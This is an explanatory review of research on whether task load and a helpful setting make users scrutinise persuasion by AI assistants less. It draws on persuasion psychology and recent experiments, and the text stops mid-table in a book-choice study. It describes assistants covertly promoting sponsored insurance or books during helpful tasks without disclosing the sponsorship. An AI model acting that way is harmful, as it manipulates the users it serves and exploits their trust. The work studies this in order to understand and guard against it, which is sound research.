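# How task load and context affect users' scrutiny of persuasion by AI assistants

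## The question, its terms and the competing explanations

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model like those behind ChatGPT, that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. Most people use one to get something done. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis of ChatGPT in which most messages asked for information or practical guidance and 30% related to paid work. An assistant can also persuade users in the middle of a task, by arguing for a product, an opinion or a decision. The question is whether the task setting makes people examine the argument less closely than they would if it reached them on its own, and if so, why.

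Suppose a user asks an assistant to plan a week in Lisbon for no more than 1,500 euros. The assistant finds flights, proposes a hotel near a metro line, keeps a running total and works out whether a museum pass pays for itself. Between the hotel and the museums, it also recommends travel insurance from one company, saying that the company settles claims fast and that its policy covers cancellation. The user asked for the rest of the plan and can use it. The insurance recommendation may be sound advice or a paid placement, and the user can't tell which from the wording.

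Research on persuasion by language models mostly leaves this situation out. The typical experiment, as Jones and colleagues describe it, asks people how strongly they agree with a statement, has a model try to change their minds, and asks again. The participants are not also getting help with a task, such as planning a trip. No experiment seems to have tested the question directly by keeping a persuasive passage identical while varying the amount of real help around it. The answer therefore has to come from experiments that each cover part of the question, and combining their results requires some theory.

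### Terms

*Scrutiny* means the effort a user puts into judging whether to accept a claim or recommendation. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from behaviour, such as when the user argues back, asks questions, checks claims, or responds better to strong arguments than to weak ones. *Counterarguing*, the sign of scrutiny that persuasion researchers have studied most closely, means thinking of points against a message while reading or hearing it. The traveller counterargues if she thinks that a cheap policy probably has a high excess. *Verification* takes more work and means checking an AI claim against a source other than the assistant, here the policy document or a price-comparison site. If she only asks the assistant whether it is sure, she scrutinises the claim without verifying it, because the reply comes from the same source.

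*Task load* is the demand that the user's work places on her attention, memory and time while she reads a message. It is high if she is keeping track of her remaining budget in her head and the fare expires in ten minutes. Only demands present while she reads count, so a hard task that she finishes before the insurance passage appears may leave no load.

*Embedded persuasion* is an attempt to change a user's belief or choice within help the user asked for. *Interleaving* means alternating helpful task steps with persuasive passages in one conversation, for example if the assistant came back to the insurer after discussing the museums and again after the restaurants. *Over-reliance* means accepting AI output that is wrong and that the user could have rejected. A traveller who buys the policy unread is careless, but she has not over-relied if the insurer is in fact a good choice. Nor has she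 over-relied if she accepts a clause that the assistant invented and that she has no means of checking.

### Scrutiny, detection and persuasion as separate outcomes

Experimenters who study embedded persuasion commonly report a *detection rate* and a *persuasion rate*. The detection rate is the share of participants who notice that the assistant was promoting something and can say what. The persuasion rate is the share who choose or adopt what the assistant promoted. Neither a low detection rate nor a high persuasion rate proves that participants applied little scrutiny.

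The traveller may scrutinise the policy closely, comparing it with two others and refusing it because it is more expensive, without detecting that the assistant had a reason to favour it. Or she may see at once that the passage is an advertisement and buy anyway, because she needs insurance and it is nearly midnight. She may also examine the policy closely and buy it because the reasons are good, in which case more scrutiny has led to more persuasion.

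In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an e-book through a search engine or a conversational assistant, with a random fifth of the catalogue sponsored. A "Sponsored" label, which told participants what they would otherwise have had to detect, did not significantly reduce persuasion. Evidently, people can know about a promotion and still be persuaded by it. How often people notice a promotion or choose a promoted book also doesn't show how hard they thought about the book. To show that a helpful setting lowers scrutiny, an experimenter needs to measure scrutiny itself, for example through the thoughts participants list after reading, their visits to outside sources, or the difference between their responses to strong and weak versions of the same message.

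### Load uses up the capacity to argue back

There are four competing explanations for the expected drop in scrutiny, and more than one may be true. The most fully developed concerns capacity. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) assume that people want to hold correct attitudes but differ across situations in how much thinking they are willing or able to do to form them. They call this thinking elaboration, which in persuasion means how far a person scrutinises the arguments that bear on the issue. In their example of a proposed tax reform, a citizen at one extreme goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and reworks his own taxes under the new rules, while one at the other extreme approves because he finds the proposer credible.

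Where a person falls between these extremes depends on motivation and ability. Distraction affects ability, and it can reduce scrutiny without the person deciding to think less carefully. As motivation or ability declines, people rely more on what Petty and Cacioppo call peripheral cues, features of the situation that can shift an attitude without the person processing the arguments. The standard example is an expert source. The traveller, for instance, would read the insurance passage while occupied with the budget. She would like to judge it properly but would have no attention to spare for exclusions and excesses, so she would rely on something simpler, perhaps the impression that the assistant knows what it is doing, and accept.

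A user can work hard on a task and still give little scrutiny to an assistant's arguments. Petty and Cacioppo distinguish elaboration from cognitive effort in general, and note that a person who elaborates little on a message may be spending most of her mental resources on another task. They give the hypothetical example of a text with interfering labels scattered through it, which would take more effort to read than a clean copy and leave less effort for weighing the arguments.

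Under their model, attitudes that rest on cues should also fade sooner, predict behaviour less well and give way more easily to opposing arguments than attitudes that rest on thought. How reassuring this is depends on what the assistant promotes. A political opinion that a busy user picks up may be gone within days, but a user persuaded to buy an insurance policy can do so in minutes and will still have it after the attitude fades.

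The heuristic-systematic model, developed in parallel, adds a rule for when people stop processing information. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, distinguish systematic processing, which is careful and effortful, from heuristic processing, in which people apply a learned shortcut such as "experts know best" to an easily noticed cue. People prefer heuristic processing, which takes less effort. They process systematically only while their actual confidence in a judgment is below the confidence they want, called the sufficiency threshold, and only as far as their capacity allows.

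Under this rule, a helpful setting could lower scrutiny without any load. Good work on the flights may raise the traveller's confidence in whatever comes next. Insurance is also a small item in a 1,500-euro trip, so she may not need much confidence about it. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, varied motivation by telling some participants that they would later discuss the topic of a persuasive message and others that they would discuss a different topic. Participants who expected to discuss the message's topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the communicator's likeability made no difference to them, though it did sway the other group. The traveller is roughly in the other group's position, since she came for help with Lisbon, not insurance. An experimenter who gives users a hard task and sees less scrutiny therefore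 has to show that they had too little capacity, rather than too little interest in the side issue.

#### An illustrative calculation

Under the capacity explanation, load can make a weak message more persuasive and a strong one less persuasive. As an example with invented numbers, let a reader's response be the number of favourable thoughts minus the number of unfavourable ones, and suppose load halves both. A weak version of the insurance passage, which says little more than that many travellers like the company, evokes 3 favourable thoughts and 6 unfavourable ones, a net of −3. Load changes the net to −1.5, so acceptance rises. A strong version, with a low price and full cancellation cover, evokes 6 favourable thoughts and 3 unfavourable ones, a net of +3. Load reduces the net to +1.5, so acceptance falls.

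If *F* is the number of favourable thoughts, *A* the number against, and *k* the share of both that remains under load, then load changes the balance from *F* − *A* to *k*(*F* − *A*). This moves the balance towards zero but never past it, so on thoughts alone the traveller still rejects the weak passage, though less firmly. But if a cue, such as her good opinion of the assistant, adds a constant +2, the weak passage scores −1 without load and +0.5 with it, so she buys only under load.

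This assumes that load removes the same share of favourable and unfavourable thoughts. It may remove more of the unfavourable ones, because arguing against a message may take more effort than agreeing with it. Suppose load leaves a third of the unfavourable thoughts and five sixths of the favourable ones. The weak passage then moves from −3 to +0.5 without any cue, and the strong one from +3 to +4. Load makes both versions more persuasive in this case, though a message that met almost no objections would become slightly less persuasive, because it would lose more favourable thoughts than objections. The strong version is therefore the more informative one to test. If load lowers its acceptance, an equal loss of thoughts is the better explanation. If load raises it, either the loss is unequal or something other than capacity is responsible.

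#### The single-route alternative

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, accept that capacity matters but reject the division into two routes. In their "unimodel", arguments and cues are both evidence, and people draw conclusions from both by applying an if-then premise they already hold. Someone who believes that expert opinions are valid can accept a claim because they take its source for an expert. Someone who believes that ozone-destroying chemicals should be banned can likewise conclude that freon should be banned when they hear that it destroys ozone. Kruglanski and Thompson compare cues and arguments to caplets and tablets of the same drug. A caplet may contain a bigger dose than a tablet, but the form itself makes no difference.

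In their model, the effect of a piece of evidence depends on how relevant, complex or noticeable it is and where it comes in the sequence. People who lack motivation or capacity register only simple, straightforward evidence. This changes the prediction about the traveller. On the two-route view, load should make her rely more on the assistant's standing as a source. On the single-route view, it should make her rely more on whatever is easiest to take in, which could equally be a brief argument ("nine euros, cancellation included"). She would not take in a long account of the assistant's credentials. To decide between the views, an experimenter would have to vary the length and type of evidence independently, so that short arguments compete with long cues. The dispute does not call the basic capacity effect into question, but it must be resolved to predict which embedded passages a busy user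 will accept.

### A helpful setting keeps the motive out of mind

The traveller might have all evening and still never wonder why the assistant prefers this insurer. The relevant idea is *persuasion knowledge*, what people know about others' motives and tactics for influencing them. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, introduced it because earlier theories had ignored what targets know about persuaders and about how to cope with persuasion. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe it as consumers' literacy in common marketing tactics and their assumptions about what marketers want from them. Nearly every adult has some persuasion knowledge, but it helps only when it comes to mind.

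Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, conclude that consumers use persuasion knowledge once they infer that a salesperson's behaviour may be motivated by a wish to persuade, and that this inference then affects how they view the salesperson. Whether they make the inference depends on how accessible the motive is and how much cognitive capacity they have free. In the experiments, busy customers used persuasion knowledge when an ulterior motive was highly accessible. When it was less accessible, they tended not to, and they rated the salesperson as more sincere than unoccupied observers did.

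The online reading notes *Persuasion and attitude change* give the reasoning behind this pattern. People first characterise another person's behaviour automatically, through perception, and correcting that impression takes higher-order thought. How readily an ulterior motive comes to mind depends on people's expectations, how strongly they associate the motive with the situation, and how often and how recently they have thought of it. A planning conversation contains far fewer reminders than a shop does that somebody wants to sell something. After ten minutes of useful help, the traveller automatically sees the assistant as helpful, and needs both spare attention and some prompt to revise that impression. The same influences imply that users' protection could grow with experience, since they should find it easier to think of the motive if advertising in assistants becomes common.

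This explanation overlaps with the capacity explanation, since load weakens scrutiny in both, but they differ over disclosure. In Petty and Cacioppo's scheme, a forewarning of persuasive intent can motivate the traveller to examine the passage, but it does not give her the attention to do so. If Campbell and Kirmani are right, a plain statement that the insurer pays for the recommendation makes the motive clear to her, and even a busy user can act on it.

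Acting on it may not mean refusing, however. Campbell and Kirmani measured what people thought of a salesperson, and a customer can find a salesperson insincere and still buy the product. Isaac and Grayson (2017), in *Beyond Skepticism*, also dispute most researchers' assumption that persuasion knowledge makes people sceptical. Across four studies, they found that access to this knowledge can make an agent more credible. A traveller who thinks about why the assistant quotes the policy terms in full might decide that an honest adviser would do the same.

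### Earlier help earns trust that carries over

Jones and colleagues summarise decades of work showing that messages also have more impact when people regard their source as expert, trustworthy or likeable, and that decision-makers rely more on human advisers who have proved accurate. If the same holds for AI assistants, the traveller would see that the assistant got the flights and the metro line right, conclude that it is a good adviser, and trust what it tells her next about the insurer.

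Whether she is entitled to trust the insurance advice because the earlier steps went well depends on what those steps are evidence of. Skill with timetables is some evidence that the assistant is competent, but almost none that it is disinterested. Still, the inference has some basis, because an assistant that had got the flights wrong would deserve less credit on insurance too. Trust may also affect how she perceives the arguments themselves. In the heuristic-systematic model, as Kruglanski and Thompson report it, a heuristic cue can bias how people perceive the content of a message, so that the same argument looks better when an expert makes it. A trusting user could therefore read the insurance passage attentively and still judge it too favorably.

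This explanation may be weakest in its claim that trust is "earned". In four experiments with advisers of differing accuracy, Jones and colleagues found that a good record increased reliance on a model only when participants received outside feedback about who had been right. Reliance tended to start high and fall with evidence of error. If that holds for trip planning, the traveller trusts the assistant from the start, and the useful steps before the insurance passage do not build that trust but give her no reason to withdraw it. Feedback is also very uneven across her trip. She learns whether the fare was real as soon as she tries to book it, but she may not learn how good the insurance policy is until she makes a claim, if she ever does.

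### People stop watching a system that usually works

Pilots and plant operators spend much of their time supervising machines, and psychologists call the tendency to supervise them too little "automation complacency". It does not require persuasion. When a system performs steadily and checks find no problems, the operator's attention shifts to tasks that plainly need it, so the operator isn't watching when the system does something that should be checked. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

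They link it to automation bias, a tendency to rely on decision aids, which leads to errors of commission (acting on bad advice) and omission (missing what the aid failed to mention). Buying a poor policy because the assistant recommended it would be an error of commission. It would be an error of omission if the traveller's bank card already included travel cover and she never thought of it because the assistant didn't mention it. She could not discover that error by reading the insurance passage more carefully.

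Complacency resembles trust from the outside, but it concerns where the traveller directs her attention rather than what she believes about the assistant. She could sincerely say that assistants make mistakes and still not open the policy document. The two also differ in which kind of track record leads to harm. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, found that operators with other tasks to do missed more failures when the automation's reliability was constant, whether low or high, than when it varied. Their monitoring seems to have lapsed more because the reliability was constant than because it was high.

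Applying research on cockpits to conversations with AI assistants still relies on an analogy. A malfunction in a flight simulator is a clear error, and the operator's job is to spot it. An insurance recommendation in a travel plan can be relevant, well phrased and free of errors, so a user who monitored perfectly for errors might not question it.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different predictions about the insurance passage when the traveller gets busier, when the assistant discloses that it has a reason to favour the insurer, and when the assistant has made mistakes earlier. Several entries below are inferences from theories developed for other settings.

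| Explanation | Task load rises | The assistant discloses its motive | The assistant has been wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Acceptance rises for a weak case and falls for a strong one | The user wants to scrutinise more, but can do so only with capacity to spare | Same as for disclosure; a user without spare capacity may treat the errors as a cue against the source |
| Hidden motive | Acceptance rises while the motive stays out of mind, and changes little once it is obvious | Suspicion rises, even in a busy user | Little change, because a mistake points to incompetence and not to a sales motive |
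| Trust | Little direct change | Acceptance falls if the disclosure costs the assistant its credibility | Acceptance falls, provided the user found out about the errors |
| Complacency | Checking declines for strong and weak cases alike | Little change, unless the disclosure redirects attention | Checking increases if performance has varied; a steady error rate may not have this effect |

If an experimenter reports only that busy users bought more policies, any of the explanations could account for the result, though trust could do so only if busy users miss errors that would otherwise have reduced their trust in the assistant. A strong version of the passage is worth adding because only the capacity explanation, in its even-handed form, implies that load should make good advice less convincing. Disclosing the assistant's motive to busy users would help distinguish the capacity explanation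 from the hidden-motive one. To test the trust explanation, the assistant could make an earlier mistake that the user discovers, about something irrelevant to sales, such as a museum's closing day.

Even a careful design might not isolate a single cause, because the processes can reinforce one another. A user who lacks the capacity to weigh the arguments relies on a cue instead, and the most readily available cue is that the assistant has been right so far. She might have refused if either the load or her trust had been absent.

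### Load during a message and load between messages

Most of the evidence for the capacity explanation comes from experiments in which people do a second task while they hear or read a message. In a conversation with an assistant, task and message usually alternate, and the text stays on the screen. The traveller finishes with the hotel, reads about the insurer, and then moves on to the museums. Chaiken and Ledgerwood recall that the heuristic-systematic model came partly from the observation that people are freer to scrutinise a message when they read it than when they hear it. Alternation alone does not reduce the traveller's capacity while she reads about the policy.

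Load can also affect her scrutiny at that moment in other ways. She may still be holding the remaining budget and two possible departure times in memory. If she has a deadline, checking the insurer leaves less time to plan the trip. She may also mean to look into the policy later. Petty and Cacioppo allow that a person can still take up the arguments if ability returns and motivation is still high. With an assistant, she doesn't need to remember them, because she can scroll back. But by then the conversation has moved on, the policy is one of twenty lines in the itinerary, and nothing reminds her that she had a doubt.

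Alternation weakens the other three explanations much less than it weakens the capacity explanation. Even if the traveller reads the persuasive passage at her leisure, a run of useful steps beforehand could have kept her from thinking of a sales motive, left her initial trust intact and let her checking lapse. A finding about simultaneous distraction therefore applies to assistants only to the extent that the user is still thinking about her work when the persuasive passage arrives. To apply the capacity explanation to interleaved conversations, experimenters would have to measure load during that passage, because the difficulty of the whole task is a poor guide to it.

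## Laboratory experiments on distracted and busy listeners

Experiments on distraction and persuasion go back to Festinger and Maccoby's *On Resistance to Persuasive Communications* (1964), in which college fraternity members heard a speech attacking fraternities. Some watched the speaker on film, while others heard the same speech over an amusing, unrelated film. Those who saw the unrelated film tended to be more persuaded. Festinger and Maccoby reasoned that people silently argue back when they hear their views attacked and that the unrelated film made this harder, but they did not measure the arguing itself.

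Osterhouse and Brock (1970), in *Distraction Increases Yielding to Propaganda by Inhibiting Counterarguing*, had participants monitor flashing lights during an unwelcome message and write down their thoughts afterwards. Distracted participants agreed more and listed fewer counterarguments. This fits the hypothesis that distraction increases agreement by inhibiting counterarguing, but it doesn't settle whether the agreement or the drop in counterarguments came first, since someone who has already been persuaded has fewer objections to write down.

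Moderate distraction can increase persuasion more than strong distraction does. Rosenblatt (1966), in *Persuasion as a function of varying amounts of distraction*, played the same talk to four groups and showed three of them irrelevant slides. Moderately distracting slides produced more persuasion than no slides, and more than one of the two strongly distracting sets. A likely reason is that listeners have to follow an argument before it can persuade them, and a strong enough distraction prevents them from following it.

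### Strong and weak arguments for a tuition rise

Testing strong arguments alongside weak ones helps to show whether distraction suppresses only objections or thinking in general. Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) did this in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*. In their first experiment, 132 students heard a case for raising tuition that was either easy or hard to refute, while keeping track of Xs that flashed on a screen at one of four rates. The table gives their mean agreement in standardised scores, where 0 is roughly the average for all the students and a difference of 1 is one standard deviation. The bottom row is calculated from the other two.

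| Case for the tuition rise | No distraction | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to refute | −0.84 | −0.46 | −0.17 | 0.23 |
| Hard to refute | 0.66 | 0.95 | −0.19 | −0.11 |
| Average of both | −0.09 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.06 |

Agreement with the weak case rose with each increase in distraction, by just over one standard deviation in total. Agreement with the strong case fell by about three quarters of a standard deviation, though it rose slightly at first. With only 16 or 17 students in each group, a difference of 0.3 could easily be due to chance, so neither that early rise nor the weak case's small lead under high distraction needs an explanation.

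The gap between the two versions is more informative than either row because it measures how well students told a good case from a bad one. The gap was 1.50 without distraction and 1.41 at the low rate, then disappeared at the medium rate. Lightly distracted students could therefore tell the cases apart almost as well as undistracted students. If the same holds for users of an assistant, ordinary light multitasking may reduce their scrutiny very little, and the loss may come fairly suddenly once the work becomes demanding.

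The results also counted against a rival account, effort justification, which comes from cognitive dissonance theory. On that account, people who work hard to follow a message they dislike justify the effort by agreeing with the message. Xs flashing at a given rate demanded the same effort whichever version was playing, so distraction should have raised agreement with both. Agreement with the strong version fell instead, which effort justification does not easily explain. In a second experiment, Petty, Wells and Brock used a position that students already favoured, so students had little need to justify their effort by changing their minds. Distraction again made strong arguments less persuasive and weak ones more persuasive.

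The thought-balance calculation gives this pattern when load removes favourable and unfavourable thoughts in equal proportion. The pattern is also the best laboratory evidence that load can reduce scrutiny itself, because people lose the ability to tell arguments apart.

Distraction may also have no effect when people have no objections ready. In a 1976 thesis, *The effects of inoculation, distraction and sensory deprivation on attitude change*, Tetlock used messages that attacked cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that few people have had to defend them. Distraction did not affect participants' comprehension, attitudes or reported thoughts. Tetlock took this to favour the counterarguing explanation over the dissonance one, since people who have never defended a belief have few counterarguments for a distraction to disrupt.

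One of his results fits that reading poorly, however. He gave some participants counterarguments beforehand, which made them more resistant. Distraction should then have had counterarguments to disrupt, yet he reports no effect of it on any measure. The thesis used a hundred people across two experiments, so he could have missed a modest effect. Still, many product recommendations resemble the case where people have no ready defences. A traveller who has never heard of an insurer may have no objections for distraction to suppress.

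### Buller's meta-analysis

In 1986, Buller published a meta-analysis of 38 studies, with results much less favourable to the distraction hypothesis. Distractions unrelated to the message generally reduced attitude change, because people understood less of what they heard. Buller found little support for the counterarguing explanation. He described the overall effect of unrelated distraction as "moderate at best", and thought its size might depend on how much mental work it takes to overcome a particular distraction.

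He treated distractions caused by the communicator's own behaviour separately, such as breaking the usual expectations of conversation. These changed attitudes through what he calls source valence, or how favourably people regard the communicator. Stiff and Mongeau (2016), in *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings*, use a similar division. Their examples of external distractors include Osterhouse and Brock's lights and an experiment in which people ate while reading a persuasive message.

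An assistant that plans a trip and recommends an insurer doesn't fit neatly into either of Buller's classes. The traveller's budget is external to the insurance message, but the assistant also produces the flight options and running totals that compete with the message for her attention, and she may like the assistant more because of them. If Buller's distinction applies here, some of the apparent effect of load could come from her liking for the assistant.

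Part of the conflict between Buller's results and those of Petty, Wells and Brock may come from averaging. The bottom row of the table pools the strong and weak cases. Its four numbers are near zero and show no clear trend, although distraction had large effects in opposite directions on the two cases. An analysis across many studies can lose the pattern in the same way if the studies differ in argument quality and the analyst doesn't sort them by it. A collection with many strong messages would show distraction reducing persuasion on average.

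Averaging does not rule out the comprehension explanation, though. Students who fail to hear an argument have no reason to reject it if it is weak or accept it if it is strong, so their agreement should drift back towards its level before the message. The tuition scores roughly follow this pattern. Agreement scores alone therefore can't show whether distracted students heard the arguments but failed to weigh them, or never took them in. An experimenter has to test their comprehension separately.

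Buller suspected that problems with the measures had prevented a fair test of the counterarguing hypothesis. Later work gives some reason to agree with him. Handley and Runnion (2011), in *Evidence That Unconscious Thinking Influences Persuasion Based on Argument Quality*, point out that many of the thoughts people list are restatements of their attitude. Someone who writes "Comprehensive exams are a bad idea" is counted as having an unfavourable thought, but may not have considered a single argument. A thought list with many such entries would be a poor test of whether counterarguing produces the attitude.

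The two results can be partly reconciled. Distraction can make people less responsive to argument quality, as the tuition experiment found, and still lower persuasion on average, as Buller found, if it also stops them understanding good messages. The explanations for the results still differ, and which one is right matters for assistants because their messages are usually written. Stiff and Mongeau describe an experiment in which people understood a difficult message best in writing, while the medium made no difference for an easy one. If poor comprehension caused most of the older effects, they should be smaller for text on a screen.

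### Distracted readers and their moods

In *Elaborative and Nonelaborative Processing of a Behavior-Related Communication*, Albarracin and Wyer (2001) measured what readers believed separately from what they concluded. In the first experiment, 83 students read a newsletter that gave either four strong or four weak arguments for compulsory final examinations at their university. A recording of quiet coffee-shop noise played in the background. While they read, half of the students also heard a loud conversation on the recording, in which a male student tried to get to know a female student.

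Before this, the students had written a letter about something that had made them very happy or very angry, then drunk cola or bitter tonic water. Albarracin and Wyer used the letter and the drink, which had nothing to do with examinations, to put the students in a good or bad mood and see how much that mood affected their judgment of the proposal.

Without the loud conversation, strong arguments produced attitudes 2.61 points more favourable than weak ones, on a scale from −5 to +5. With it, the difference shrank to 0.62, which repeats the pattern of the tuition result. But the students had also rated how likely each consequence described in the newsletter was, and the difference between strong and weak arguments on these ratings was about the same for distracted readers (2.10 points on a scale from 0 to 10) as for undistracted ones (2.08). The distracted students had evidently understood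 the newsletter and judged its claims. Albarracin and Wyer conclude that these students failed to combine their judgments into an overall view of the proposal, and found no sign that distraction had stopped them refuting the individual arguments.

The distracted students relied on their mood instead. Those in a good mood were 1.79 points more favourable to the examinations than those in a bad mood. Among undistracted students, those in a good mood were slightly less favourable. Albarracin and Wyer's statistical models also suggest that the distracted students' attitudes then shaped their beliefs about the consequences, through wishful thinking and rationalisation. These models are based on correlations among about 40 students in each condition, so they are weaker evidence than the differences between the experimental groups.

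For someone using an assistant, this result is more troubling than a failure of comprehension would be. A user could read an insurance recommendation, correctly judge that its promise of fast claims handling is doubtful, and still form a favourable view of the policy because she is pleased that her trip is coming together. Asking her afterwards what the recommendation claimed would not reveal the problem. This experiment doesn't show whether satisfaction with useful help has the same effect as the mood left by a letter and a soft drink.

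In another experiment, 164 students had ten minutes with the newsletter instead of five, and distraction no longer changed how much argument strength affected their attitudes. Albarracin and Wyer take this to mean that the extra time let distracted readers finish forming an attitude from what they had read. But most of the convergence came from the undistracted students. The difference between strong and weak arguments fell from 2.61 to 1.05 points for them, while it rose from 0.62 to 1.10 for distracted students. The undistracted students seem to have used the extra time to bring in their own knowledge about examinations, nearly all of it unfavourable. Even with ten minutes, mood still moved the distracted students' attitudes by 1.16 points.

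### Distraction after the message

The experiment by Handley and Runnion comes closer to interleaving than the others, because its main distraction came after the message. They played 144 students a recorded message in favor of final examinations, again with strong or weak arguments. One group gave their opinions immediately. Another had three minutes to think about the message first. A third group spent those three minutes on a memory task, watching a series of numbers and pressing a key whenever one matched the number two places earlier.

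Only the students who did a memory task after the message rated the strong arguments reliably higher than the weak ones. On a nine-point scale, they gave the strong case 6.62 and the weak case 5.44, a gap of 1.18 points. The gap was 0.42 points for students who answered at once and 0.25 for those who had time to think. If work that follows a message prevented people from evaluating it, the memory-task group should have shown the smallest gap. Handley and Runnion interpret the result as unconscious thought, in which the mind continues to work on the message while attention is elsewhere.

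That goes further than the data allow. The difference was reliable in only one of the three groups, which does not establish that the groups differ from each other, and the test for a difference between them was not significant. The groups were also small, with 18 to 33 students hearing each version under each condition. Handley and Runnion say that other researchers should replicate the result before anyone revises the theories. They also discuss a rival explanation, that distracted people simply report the impression they formed while listening, but they think it fits their data badly.

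In Handley and Runnion's experiment, three minutes of demanding work after a message did not visibly damage people's judgment of it. This result needs careful interpretation because the recording ran at 220 words a minute, a speed they chose to make conscious thought difficult during the message. The experiment therefore combined pressure during the message with a distraction after it. A user who reads a recommendation at her own speed before returning to her spreadsheet faces only the distraction.

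### Noticing that someone is trying to persuade

Distraction may also keep people from noticing that someone is trying to persuade them. In Rosenblatt's experiment, undistracted listeners were more suspicious than distracted ones of the talk's intent to persuade, and they were less persuaded than the moderately distracted group. Part of what looks like reduced counterarguing in the early experiments may therefore have been reduced suspicion.

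Campbell and Kirmani's sales experiments support the same conclusion, since busy customers tended to overlook a motive that was not obvious. The encounter itself keeps a customer busy because she has to follow what the salesperson is saying, think of replies and decide whether to buy, while an observer only has to watch.

A user working with an assistant is in the customer's position, and also has her own task to finish. Customers are busier than observers, but they are also the ones the salesperson is being pleasant to, and they may prefer to think the pleasantness is genuine. Comparing the two roles cannot by itself separate the effect of this preference from the effect of limited attention. Either could make a user slow to suspect an assistant that has been helping her, but a lighter workload would reduce only the effect of limited attention.

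A warning can make a busy person suspicious of a message they would not otherwise question. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) presents two meta-analyses of experiments in which people learned that a persuasive message was coming. It also cites an earlier meta-analysis by Benoit of 12 studies, in which warned participants were less persuaded than unwarned ones. The average correlation was .18, a small effect equivalent to about 3% of the variation in people's responses.

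Wood and Quinn found that the effect of a warning depends on when researchers measure attitudes. Warned people tended to resist the message and strengthen their own position after it arrived, but they moved towards it beforehand on topics they cared little about. Wood and Quinn's explanation for this early shift is that people dislike the prospect of being persuaded, and have less to be embarrassed about if they already partly agree. Earlier experiments suggest that such shifts are short-lived, since people returned to their original opinion when the experimenter cancelled the message.

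Whether a warning can help a busy person depends on how warnings work. One explanation is that a warning prompts people to think of counterarguments. Wood and Quinn note that distraction or lack of time should then weaken its effect, which would make warnings least useful to the people who most need them. Another explanation is reactance, the urge to defend one's freedom to hold an opinion when someone threatens it. Reactance requires hardly any thought about the issue, so a busy person could resist almost as well as anyone else, but would resist good arguments as well as bad ones.

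The warning experiments also used messages that opposed what participants already believed, and much of the resistance came from people defending those beliefs. A traveller with no opinion about an insurer has no such belief to defend, so a warning that works well against a political speech could do much less against a product recommendation.

### Believing under load

Gilbert and his colleagues proposed a more basic reason why load favours belief. They argued that people accept a statement as they understand it and need a further, effortful step to reject it. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, taught participants invented definitions of supposedly foreign words. Shortly after each definition, a signal told them whether it was true or false. On some trials, a tone interrupted them and they had to respond to it. These interruptions made participants more likely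 to later remember false definitions as true, but no more likely to remember true definitions as false.

Distraction can affect people's judgments as well as their memory. In *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone gave people crime reports in which the colour of the text marked some statements as false. Readers who had to search for digits at the same time recommended longer prison sentences when the false statements made the crime sound worse, even though they knew what the colour meant.

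Critics have since narrowed the claim. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, argued that Gilbert's materials made false statements unusually hard to remember as false. Learning that an invented word does not mean "doctor" gives a person almost no information to remember. When the researchers used statements that were informative when false, interruption no longer made people more likely to remember them as true. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009), in *You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read*, found that people with relevant knowledge rejected false statements even under load.

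These criticisms suggest that automatic belief is a risk mainly on unfamiliar topics rather than a general rule. A busy traveller would probably still reject a claim that Lisbon is in Spain, but she has no comparable knowledge of how quickly a particular insurer pays. Participants in Gilbert's experiments were also told which statements were false, an advantage the traveller lacks, and load made them worse at retaining those corrections. The nearest equivalent in a conversation would be a correction that reaches the user while she is busy with something else.

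### From a fixed message to a conversation

The distractions in these experiments, such as counting Xs or overhearing a stranger's attempt at flirtation, were of no use to participants. A user working with an AI assistant has a reason to keep her attention on her work, and the assistant that interrupts it with a recommendation is also the one getting it done. Because the distractions and messages in the experiments came from separate sources, the researchers could not observe what happens when people are both grateful for help and short of attention.

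The messages were also fixed recordings that could not answer a student's objections to the tuition rise, which is partly why counterarguing protected the students. If the traveller says that a cheap policy probably has a high excess, by contrast, the assistant may reply with a reassuring figure, a comparison with a competitor or an honest admission. Because an objection can prompt more persuasion, a user who objects more will not necessarily be harder to persuade. A busy user who skips the discussion might even hear less of the case for the product.

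Control over time may be the largest difference. Albarracin and Wyer supervised their students and told them to read the newsletter only once, because distracted students might otherwise have made up for the noise by taking longer. Users of an assistant can reread a passage, leave it until the budget is finished or open the insurer's own terms in another window. The experimenters could therefore measure how load affects people who cannot slow down, but not how often people would slow down if they were free to.

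## Experiments in which an assistant promotes something while it helps

Since 2024, several research groups have run experiments on AI assistants that help with a task and promote something in the same conversation. The largest is the book-choosing study by Salvi and colleagues.

### Choosing a book

Salvi and colleagues recruited 2,012 people in the United States who read e-books at least one or two days a week. About 400 took part in each of five conditions. Each participant picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, expecting to receive it. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others chatted with an assistant that ran on one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each time the assistant searched the catalogue, it retrieved the five closest matches, one of which the software had randomly marked as sponsored. The search engine also treated a fifth of its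 results as sponsored, so anyone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

| Condition | How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Listed first, without a label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | Shown first, with the catalogue's own description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | The assistant argued for them and did not mention sponsorship | 61.2% | 17.9% |
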